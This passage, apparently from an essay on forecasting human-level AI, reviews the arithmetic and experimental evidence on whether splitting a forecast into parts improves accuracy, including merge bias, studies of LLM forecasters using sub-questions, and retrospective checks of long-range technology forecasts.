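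| Number of parts | Median if all must finish | Median if any is enough | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2050 | 2050 | 10 years |
| 2 | 2055 | 2045 | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 2058 | 2042 | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 2061 | 2039 | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 2065 | 2035 | 5.9 years |

Project planners use the term "merge bias" for the delay that arises when a milestone depends on several parts all being finished. In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. Both will finish on time only 36% of the time, and adding a third test with the same odds would reduce that to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose schedule had 57 lines of work leading into one milestone, and says nobody had carried out a schedule risk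 analysis. If the 57 were independent, each would need an almost 99% chance of finishing on time for the milestone to have an even chance of being on time.

Merge bias is largest when the parts have similar dates and wide uncertainty. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project of this kind, in which a standard planning method (PERT) would have led the manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias almost disappears if one stage is far behind the others. With medians of 2030, 2035 and 2060 and the same standard deviation of 10 years, the combined median is still about 2060. The combined forecast then depends almost entirely on the slowest stage, and errors in the other two hardly matter.

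Correlation affects dates differently from products. Three required stages with a correlation of 0.5 have a combined median of about 2056, and if they always move together the median returns to 2050. Stages of the same technology probably are correlated, because a recession could delay all of them and better AI could speed them all up. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will therefore put the date too late if every stage must finish, and too early if any pathway is enough. In both cases the range will also be too narrow. The standard deviation in the last row of the table is as small as 5.9 years only because the calculation assumes that the errors in its ten very uncertain dates are unrelated.

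The latest-date rule also assumes that no stage has to wait for another, or that the dates already allow for the wait. If software work can't begin until the scans are ready, the forecaster has to add the time the software work will take to the date of the scans.

### Averaging over conditions

In some decomposed forecasts, forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome under each of several scenarios, then average the estimates, weighting each by the probability of its scenario. This rule is known as the law of total probability. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI by 2045 a 50% chance if investment keeps growing and a 20% chance if it stalls. With a 60% chance that investment grows and a 40% chance that it stalls, the overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

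Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how random error passes through this rule. Their model, borrowed from psychological testing, treats each stated probability as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the person's underlying opinion, which may be wrong. They expressed the error of the total in terms of the errors in the parts and the correlations between them. They concluded that splitting can reduce random error considerably, particularly when people can judge the parts more precisely than the whole.

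In the investment example, suppose all three judgements have unrelated errors of 10 percentage points. The errors in the two conditional probabilities partly cancel and contribute about 7 points to the total. The error in the chance of growth contributes only 3 points, because it shifts weight between two conditional probabilities that are just 30 points apart. Since the errors are unrelated, they combine to about 8 points, slightly better than a direct judgement with an error of 10.

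If the forecaster instead thinks investment matters much more, and gives 90% if it grows and 10% if it stalls, the same error in the chance of growth contributes 8 points, and the total error rises to about 11. If the conditional judgements are no easier than before, splitting has made the forecast worse, because most of the difficulty now lies in predicting investment. Sigrún Andradottir and Vicki Bier's *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (1998) examines this choice between more and less informative conditions. It agrees with the conventional wisdom of decision analysts when forecasters can estimate the probabilities of the conditions reasonably precisely, which is hard to do for events decades away.

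Ravinder and colleagues found that adding conditions reduces error only up to a point. Andradottir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, objected that earlier analyses had assumed people judge each condition with the same precision however many there are, which is unrealistic and sometimes impossible. Someone can easily be off by 10 percentage points on each of two conditions, but with a hundred conditions whose probabilities add up to 100%, the average error can't exceed 2 percentage points. When Andradottir and Bier let precision change with the number of conditions, they found cases where splitting never helps, others where it always helps, and others where it helps only near the best number. So no default, such as always using five scenarios, is safe.

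*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) provides some experimental evidence that combining separate judgments can reduce error. Business students answered general-knowledge questions more consistently and accurately when they judged the parts separately and then combined them, apparently because this reduced random error and made their probabilities less extreme. But those questions had known answers, whereas the conditions in a forecast for 2045 are themselves uncertain.

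### Shared bias and wrong structure

Random error is the part of a forecast's error that shows up as inconsistency. Splitting a question into parts can average it out, but so can asking more people. The AI Impacts surveys pool so many answers that their dates for human-level AI already contain little random error, so splitting the question would not have reduced it much further. Splitting could reduce a single forecaster's random error much more.

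Neither method removes a bias shared by all the parts. If everyone overestimates each of three factors by 20%, the product is 73% too high, and the average of a thousand such products is also 73% too high. Adding estimates or taking the latest of several dates doesn't magnify the bias. If every stage date is ten years too early, so is the latest one. Splitting a forecast into parts helps with bias only if people are less biased about the parts than about the whole, and we can't tell from the error formulas whether they are.

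A decomposed forecast can be precise without being accurate. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) compares a direct guess of the chance that an opponent will attack with a calculation from the opponent's odds of success and how much the opponent values not attacking. It reports a variance of about 0.056 for the guess and 0.000022 for the calculation, and concludes that decomposition tends to be more precise. But the paper assumes almost complete ignorance for the direct guess, and the second figure appears to be only the noise in its computer simulation. The paper's assumptions imply a two-thirds probability of attack when there is no defence. Estimating that probability from 10,000 random draws, the number used in the paper, gives a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000, which is 0.000022. More draws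 would reduce the variance further without improving the judgement.

The structure of a forecast can also be wrong. Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier, whose account Cho summarises, separate errors in the estimates from errors in the model, such as leaving out an important part, using the wrong formula or ignoring dependence between parts. The wrong formula can change the result a great deal. For example, three parts each dated 2050 give a median of 2058 if all are required stages, but 2042 if each is a separate pathway. Experts may well disagree about which structure applies to human-level AI, since some might regard robotics as essential and others as one route among several.

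Leaving out a stage can cause a larger error than misjudging one. If a forecast of 2058 is based on three required stages but misses a fourth with a median of 2080, the true median is about 2080 and the forecast is about 22 years too early. More careful work on the three listed stages would not reduce that error. A holistic forecaster might do better by adding some years for unknown obstacles, although nobody could check whether the allowance was the right size. With a written list of stages, someone else can notice what is missing.

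The way a forecaster divides a problem can change people's judgements. Cho describes an experiment by Martin Weber in which people who rated cars on depreciation and yearly running costs separately gave the two together more weight than other people gave to the single item "cost per mile". Those people were judging importance rather than forecasting, but something similar could happen with obstacles to brain emulation. Someone who divides scanning into six problems and leaves software as one may think scanning is the harder stage because it takes up more of the list.

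## Experiments that compare estimates made in parts and as a whole

Experiments can test whether people judge the parts of a forecast better than the whole, which arithmetic can't settle. Researchers ask similar people the same question, either whole or in parts, and compare their answers with the truth. Because the truth has to be available, they have used facts from almanacs, tasks that take hours or weeks, and events that resolve within months. Nobody can test forecasts of a date decades away like this until that date has come.

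### Guessing quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong tested their own conditions for splitting an estimate into parts on 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person either to guess quantities directly or to estimate parts whose product gave each quantity. The participants made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities in total.

They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the inverse, whichever is larger. A perfect guess scores 1, and a guess of double or half the true value scores 2. The table shows the average (geometric mean) for each problem, and the last column is one error ratio divided by the other.

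| Quantity (US unless stated) | True answer | Error when guessed directly | Error when guessed in parts | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times better |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times worse |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times worse |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times worse |
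| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times better |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times worse |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times better |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times better |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times better |
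| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times better |

Splitting improved six of the ten estimates and worsened four. Only five of the differences were statistically significant: the improvements on the coin, the area, the car accidents and the wheat, and the worse result on Argentine immigrants. Car accidents showed one of the largest improvements. People who guessed the number directly were off by a factor of 93, while people who estimated it from parts were off by a factor of less than 2. On Argentine immigrants, splitting increased the error from a factor of about 5 to about 47.

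MacGregor and Armstrong report "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy" on the six large quantities, which overstates the gain. They subtracted one error ratio from the other for each quantity and took the median difference, 19.78, but ratios should be compared by division. For athletic shoes, the error ratio fell from 19.95 to 15.85. Subtracting gives 4.10, which looks like a fourfold gain, but dividing shows that the error shrank by a factor of only 1.3. Calculated by division, the median improvement is a factor of three or four on the six large quantities and about 1.3 across all ten.

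The gain also depends on the definition of an extreme number. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined it as one with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after looking at earlier studies. Under their first definition, the area of the United States would be excluded, and the median gain on the other five would be 1.7 times.

They had expected splitting to help with large, unfamiliar numbers because people have little feel for them. In a 1975 paper, Armstrong himself wrote that people sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station, when the figure was 66.5 million, and other researchers cited his number without questioning it. Splitting can replace a number like that with smaller ones that people can picture, but it can also introduce large numbers into a question with a small answer. The question about Argentine immigrants has a small answer, but its parts included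 the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. That accounts for only a little of the 47-fold error, so most of it must have come from the other parts.

The spread of the answers suggests another explanation: splitting simply made people's answers larger. The 75th-percentile answer rose in nine of the ten problems and the 25th-percentile answer in eight. Half of the direct guesses about car accidents lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million, so almost any increase would have improved them. Half of the direct guesses about Argentine immigrants lay between 2,000 and 20,000, which included the true figure of 2,800. Splitting moved that range to between 4,000 and 550,000, above the true figure.

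Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found the same upward shift but no significant gain in accuracy. They also used almanac quantities, but asked for a spread of values instead of a single guess, including a high value that the truth should exceed only 1% of the time and a low value that it should fall below only 1% of the time. People either judged the quantity directly, estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, or chose their own parts and formula. Neither form of splitting significantly changed accuracy or calibration, and it made no difference who had chosen the parts. People who judged directly tended to guess too low, with the truth often above their highest value, while those who split the question tended to guess too high, with the truth often below their lowest.

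That experiment should have suited decomposition because, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion and colleagues told participants the population of the United States, and participants rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. So a forecaster's feeling that the parts are easier to estimate is weak evidence that decomposition will help.

These results are compatible if direct guesses about big quantities are usually too low and splitting raises them. Splitting would then improve the answer a lot when the direct guess is far too low, replace one error with another when the guess is moderately low, and make the answer worse when the guess is about right. MacGregor and Armstrong report a third experiment, by Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), which found splitting more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, one of them a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. This result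 also fits, though it could equally support the explanation about big numbers.

Splitting a question into parts reduced overconfidence slightly. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and were 10.9% of the time. Those who guessed in parts expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. The gap was about four percentage points smaller for guesses made in parts, but only because people were less confident, since slightly fewer of their answers were within 10% of the truth.

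Most forecast dates for human-level AI don't involve extreme numbers. A wait of 25 years is closer in size to the quantities for which splitting an estimate into parts did little or did harm. If splitting tends to raise estimates, it would also produce later dates, which would be an improvement only if direct forecasts are too early. (Respondents in the AI Impacts surveys who had just considered particular occupations did give later dates, though their question also differed in other ways.) Some quantities within a forecast are extreme, such as the number of operations per second needed to simulate a brain. Few people have any intuition about these, so the case for splitting them is much stronger.

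### Judging how likely something is

Forecasts about technology are often probabilities, and the experimental results on probabilities are also mixed. The result most favourable to decomposition comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which business students gave more consistent and accurate answers to 32 general-knowledge questions when they worked in parts. To judge whether city A is larger than city B, for instance, a student might first estimate how likely A is to be the capital, then how likely A is to be larger if it is the capital and if it is not. The overall probability is the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely A is to be the capital or not.

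The averaging rule probably explains part of the gain. A weighted average always lies between the two conditional probabilities, so it pulls overconfident estimates towards the middle. Multiplying probabilities doesn't have this effect, because each extra factor below 100% makes the result smaller.

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) tested whether multiplying component probabilities improves real forecasts. They asked 36 people for the probability of compound events, such as two things both happening. They also asked for the probability of one event and the probability of the other given the first, and multiplied the two. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

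Splitting may have had little room to improve accuracy, because people judged compound events directly about as well as they judged single ones. Wright and colleagues also expected people who gave stable, logically coherent probabilities to be more accurate, but found only a weak connection. That weakens one common argument for decomposed forecasts, that their numbers are consistent with each other.

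Few other researchers have made the comparison. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 25 years of work on forecasting by judgement in 2006 and were surprised by how seldom anyone had tested split forecasts against a control group. They wrote that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith", or on the fact that a forecast in parts leaves a record its author can defend. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, the forum post that quotes this review, points out that even the few existing tests are of limited use to people who forecast events, because they concern curves such as monthly sales. A forecaster of AI typically lists several things that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. When a reader objected that the evidence against splitting seemed just as weak as the evidence for it, the author changed the post's title to the current, neutral one.

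### Extending a trend and planning a task

Experiments on extending curves are relevant to AI because many AI forecasts extend a trend. Lawrence and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Robert Edmundson in which people estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation in a series separately. Forecasts that combined these estimates were more accurate than those of people who extended the whole curve by eye. In a later experiment by Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson, several special events had disturbed the same period, and people did better when they estimated the effect of each event separately.

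Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, found the opposite. Online workers, most of them chosen for experience in sales or management, received a computer's forecast of two weeks of food sales at Walmart and could earn a bonus by improving it. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw the parts the program had added together to produce it, which were the general level of sales, the weekly and yearly patterns, and the effect of events such as Memorial Day. A third group could also edit each part. Seeing the parts reduced harmful changes, but being able to edit them produced very uneven results and, overall, the most harmful changes.

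The most likely reason the results conflict is that the experiments had different starting points. Edmundson compared people who split the curve with people who judged it by eye, which people do badly. Feddersen's participants began with a forecast that a program had already fitted to years of data, and they had little information beyond that data. Splitting can therefore be more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than a formula. For AI, this favours using a measured trend, where one exists, over a person's separate guesses about what drives it.

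Two studies from 2004 come closest to date forecasting. In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate*, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans studied the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They asked people to predict how long jobs such as formatting a document or preparing food would take them, and had some of them list the steps first. Those who listed the steps gave longer estimates, which in several of the experiments were closer to the actual time. The effect was larger for complicated jobs.

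The people who listed steps still gave one overall estimate, and nobody added up times for the steps, so this was not quite a decomposed forecast. Listing the steps reminded them of work they would otherwise have forgotten, which helped because their estimates were predictably too short. The errors in forecasts of AI are less predictable, and on recent benchmark questions most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. A method that mainly lengthens estimates would have made those forecasts worse.

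Magne Jørgensen compared the two approaches more directly in *Top-down and bottom-up expert estimation of software development effort*. Seven teams of software professionals each estimated two projects, one as a whole and the other by adding up its activities. Estimating a project as a whole seemed to work only when the team could remember a very similar finished project, so Jørgensen advised companies to add up the parts unless they had such a project to refer to. With seven teams this is suggestive at best, but the advice is useful for human-level AI and whole brain emulation because nobody has finished a similar project. Adding up the parts is not automatically better, however. Jørgensen's professionals had written and tested software before and knew roughly how long each activity takes, while nobody has scanned a human brain in the detail that emulation requires.

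### AI forecasters and sub-questions

AI has made these experiments much easier, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of real forecasting questions, both whole and in parts. niplav (2024), the pseudonymous blogger who wrote the forum post, had worked out that four people could run a small test of multiplied probabilities in an afternoon, but ran one on the language model GPT-4 instead. On 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after the model's training, direct forecasts had an average log score of -0.439 and multiplied ones -0.206, where zero is perfect. niplav had thought it 75% likely that the direct forecasts would score better.

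The test was not a fair one, though, because GPT-4 was told to give only a number when it forecast directly, but to write out the necessary conditions and a probability for each before giving the total when it forecast in parts. The model did far more reasoning when it worked in parts, and niplav suspects that this extra reasoning improved the forecasts enough to outweigh some harm from multiplying the probabilities.

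A larger test found no benefit. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 37 additions to a plain request for a forecast on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

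Three of the additions were instructions to work in parts, either by breaking the question into events, by making a rough calculation from smaller estimates, or by giving separate probabilities for each period before the deadline, as one might when forecasting a date. These changed the Brier score by 0.007, 0.008 and -0.008 respectively, and none of the changes was statistically significant. An instruction to reason by Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability using a separate estimate for each piece of evidence, made the score 0.030 worse. In a follow-up, a prompt written by superforecasters made it 0.023 worse. With that prompt, the models had to name two or three related statements and give new odds assuming each was true.

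These were small changes of wording, and the models were weak by today's standards. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models with more help. It used 500 questions drawn at random from a set of 1,499 about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a certain eye drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro read all of this along with the original research before it gave a probability for the main question.

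Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with the sub-questions. The 95% intervals overlap (0.122 to 0.161 without sub-questions, 0.115 to 0.149 with them), but overlap alone doesn't show that the gain was luck, because both scores come from the same questions and an unusually hard set would raise both. Resampling the questions many times is a better check. Gemini scored better with the sub-questions in 94.4% of the samples, which suggests that they help but falls just short of the usual 95% threshold.

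Even if the gain is real, splitting may not have caused it. The version with sub-questions had more research, and GPT-5 did that extra research two days after the rest, which could have helped because all the questions were due to close within about ten weeks. Bosse and colleagues did not run a version with the same amount of extra research and no sub-questions. Gemini also read the answers to the sub-questions and then made an overall judgement instead of combining them by a rule, much like the people who listed their steps first in Kruger and Evans's experiments.

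A Brier score can be separated into calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often events happen, and refinement, which is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Sub-questions cut Gemini's calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008 but also lowered its refinement slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. On the full set of questions, all the models had overestimated the probability of "yes", so a simple correction to every forecast might have achieved some of the same gain without sub-questions.

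*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of related questions from the effect of extra work. Its system takes a question, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1%, and generates others whose answers must be consistent with the answer to the first, such as whether the candidate will win by at least 5%. A forecasting model answers each question separately. Then a second model reads the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and adjusts the whole set, which it was trained to do. On 1,587 recent questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

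Running the original forecaster ten times on the same question and combining the answers improved it by 6.6%, so repetition alone accounted for about two-thirds of the full method's gain. Making the separate probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic improved it by only 2.8%. When the researchers withheld the written reasoning and kept only the numbers, the full method improved it by just 2.7%. The related questions seem to help mainly because answering them turns up evidence and arguments.

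A forecaster who splits a question into parts also has to choose the right parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. They then had the models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times, and identified the sub-questions on which the finished forecasts differed. The two sets of sub-questions overlapped less than they would have after random shuffling. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model named the sub-question of whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

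The models' lists can still be useful, because a sub-question on which every forecast agrees doesn't count as a match, even if it matters a great deal to the outcome. But the result suggests that if an AI or a person is asked to list the stages of human-level AI before thinking the forecast through, the list may be sensible and still leave out the assumptions the answer depends on.

### Combining the parts by rule or by judgement

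Once a forecaster has the parts, they can either calculate the answer or judge it. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system called AuditForecast that calculates it. The system starts with a base probability, if possible from a standard quantitative model, and then looks for relevant facts that the model leaves out. Each fact gets a multiplier, which the system applies to the odds. If the base probability is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A fact with a multiplier of 2 makes them 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%.

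One experiment compared AuditForecast with an agent that searches the web, weighs what it finds in prose and then names a probability. Both used the model GPT-5.4. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in April and May 2026, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.1225 and the other agent 0.1342 (lower is better). On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.0870 and 0.1028. AuditForecast also scored better than the probabilities implied by market prices on both.

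Much of this advantage probably comes from the quantitative models, because many of the Polymarket questions were about whether a price would pass some threshold, and there are good formulas for that. When the researchers let the agent combine the factors by judgement instead of by a rule, and kept everything else the same, the score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0815. A difference of 0.005 on 37 events could easily be luck. Skipping the check that removed overlapping factors worsened the score slightly more, to 0.0824, as one would expect if correlated errors are the main danger in multiplication.

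*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its system keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and the language model revises both after each search without a fixed rule. A version in which the model estimated how strongly each piece of evidence pointed to "yes", and a formula then updated the probability, was less accurate. This system and AuditForecast differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't settle whether rules or judgement work better. One plausible explanation may be that AuditForecast can often start from market data, while this formula relied entirely on the model's guesses about the evidence. Most parts of a forecast of human-level AI would also rely on guesses.

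The cleanest test of calculated against direct probabilities uses invented situations in which the right answer is known exactly. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short files of evidence. In one file, newspapers with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The models gave the probability that the plant would close. In separate conversations, they gave the probability that one of the newspapers was careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper was careful and if it was careless. The average of the two closure probabilities, weighted by how likely the newspaper was to be careful or careless, should equal the direct answer, as in the experiment on business students.

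Unlike the students, the models gained little from splitting the question into parts. Depending on the model, the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 39% to 49% of cases. The average error fell slightly for three of the seven models and rose for the other four. When the file stated every probability, the models were nearly exact either way. When it used phrases such as "most sources are careful", they misjudged the parts about as badly as the whole, so splitting didn't help. Nor did splitting help by averaging out random error. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers varied the most when Potash reworded the questions, so it had the most random error to remove, but splitting made its answers worse.

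Splitting questions was more useful for detecting unreliable answers. When a model's direct and calculated answers were at least as far apart as 50% and 62%, its direct answer was on average two to five times as wrong as when the two nearly agreed. Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But people can use this check on a forecast for 2050, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The gap between the AI Impacts surveys' dates for tasks and for occupations is a warning of this kind. However, a gap doesn't show which answer to keep. When the two were far apart, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Potash could tell only because the right answers were already known.

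## The record of past technology forecasts by method

Several researchers have checked how long-range technology forecasts from the 1960s turned out. Some also sorted the forecasts by method, which should make their work the best evidence on how reliable different methods are over long horizons. But they mostly compared expert judgement with trend extrapolation, and hardly anyone has compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones.

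### Hits and misses on dates

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used about 300 old forecasts that their company had collected for the US Department of Defense. Each forecast gave a year for some event, and they counted it as a success if the event happened within a margin on either side of that year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

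By this test, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the test allows them larger errors, with a margin of six years for a twenty-year forecast and eighteen months for a five-year one.

Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Knowing whether an event will happen is not much help to someone who wants a date for human-level AI. For example, the AI researchers who in 2024 expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 were right that it would, but their date was about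 28 years too late.

Carie Mullins, one of the same team, later repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), using only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The foundation picked 17 documents, such as *The Limits to Growth* (1972). One contained no forecasts of its own. From the other 16, her team extracted 769 forecasts, managed to check 435 and analysed 423, again with the 30% rule. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Unlike in the earlier study, the time horizon made no difference to accuracy, but this study had no forecasts of under ten years to compare with the longer ones.

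Both studies have problems with their samples. Fye's team removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, but those are the most like forecasts of human-level AI. Open Philanthropy chose the documents for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, so they were probably better than average. Mullins's team could not check 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, because they ran out of time or found no good record of the outcome.

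Her sample also mixed technology forecasts with forecasts of population, farming and energy. One was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000, which would have been easy to predict. If forecasters extended trends for slow-moving quantities like population and asked experts about everything else, trend extrapolation would look more accurate even if the method itself added nothing.

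Open Philanthropy thought it had learned little from the study it funded. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Nobody had assigned the methods to questions at random, so a more accurate method may simply have had easier questions. Both studies used random guesses as a baseline, which the foundation found unconvincing. It would have preferred a poll of educated people at the time or a straight-line extrapolation from earlier data.

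### Twenty to thirty years ahead

Long-range forecasts look far better in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, each scoring one statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

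Much of the gap between 0.76 and 14% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, offered one for sale, or used one even experimentally. A technology that the novelist predicted in 1991 for 2020 and that arrived in 1999 would count as a hit, but the 30% rule would make it a miss because it came more than a decade too early. The 0.76 therefore mostly measures skill at predicting whether a technology will arrive, which Fye and colleagues found experts to be good at.

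Other choices pushed the score both up and down. Kott and Perconti dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became an unconditional prediction, which penalized cautious forecasters. They scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the forecast period ended. They also kept statements that contradicted each other, which guaranteed some errors. For example, one forecaster expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. But they raised the score by not counting important technologies that all five sources had missed. Both men also held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and recommend such forecasts for planning research, so they were not neutral judges of the forecasts' value.

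They sorted the statements by subject but not by method, and declined to compare the five forecasters. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) had found a similar split among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data.

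Albright attributed the forecasters' success to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow. If so, some of the success credited to expert judgement came from extrapolating trends. That success doesn't make dates for human-level AI more trustworthy, because a trend in computing speed doesn't measure how close machines are to matching people.

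### Expert surveys against cost trends

The most careful comparison of judgement with data is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), which covers six energy technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen from water. The judgements came from expert elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range as well as a best estimate. The data-based forecasts came from four models built on two simple laws. The researchers checked both against actual costs in 2019.

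One of the laws is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aeroplane manufacture in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. If C₀ is the cost when total production is Q₀, the cost at a later total Q is:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, that is about 0.8, a fall of 20%, so three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. Under the other law, Moore's law applied to cost, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production.

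The models did better than the experts. Their medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Each forecast also gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. But both methods were too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

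Meng and colleagues warned against concluding that models usually forecast better than experts. They had only six technologies, which shared many of the same policies and markets, and no forecast ran for more than ten years. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to forecast in real time, in surveys between 2007 and 2016, whereas the researchers produced the model forecasts afterwards. The researchers used only data from before each starting date, but they could choose laws that already had a good reputation. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had tested six such laws in the same way on 62 technologies, and Wright's law forecast most accurately.

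Forecasts of battery prices were even more pessimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper's own forecast for 2050 is $27, based on costs falling 28% with each doubling of production and production growing 60% a year.

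That forecast depends on more judgement than it appears to. If both rates continued until 2050, the price would fall below $1. Getting from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, or about six years if production grows at 60% a year. The $27 forecast therefore seems to depend on growth slowing sharply, and when it slows matters more than the exact slope of the curve.

Experts may have social reasons to be cautious. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs at Imperial College London, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast. He had checked offshore wind forecasts from 2014 and found that costs fell faster than any of them predicted.

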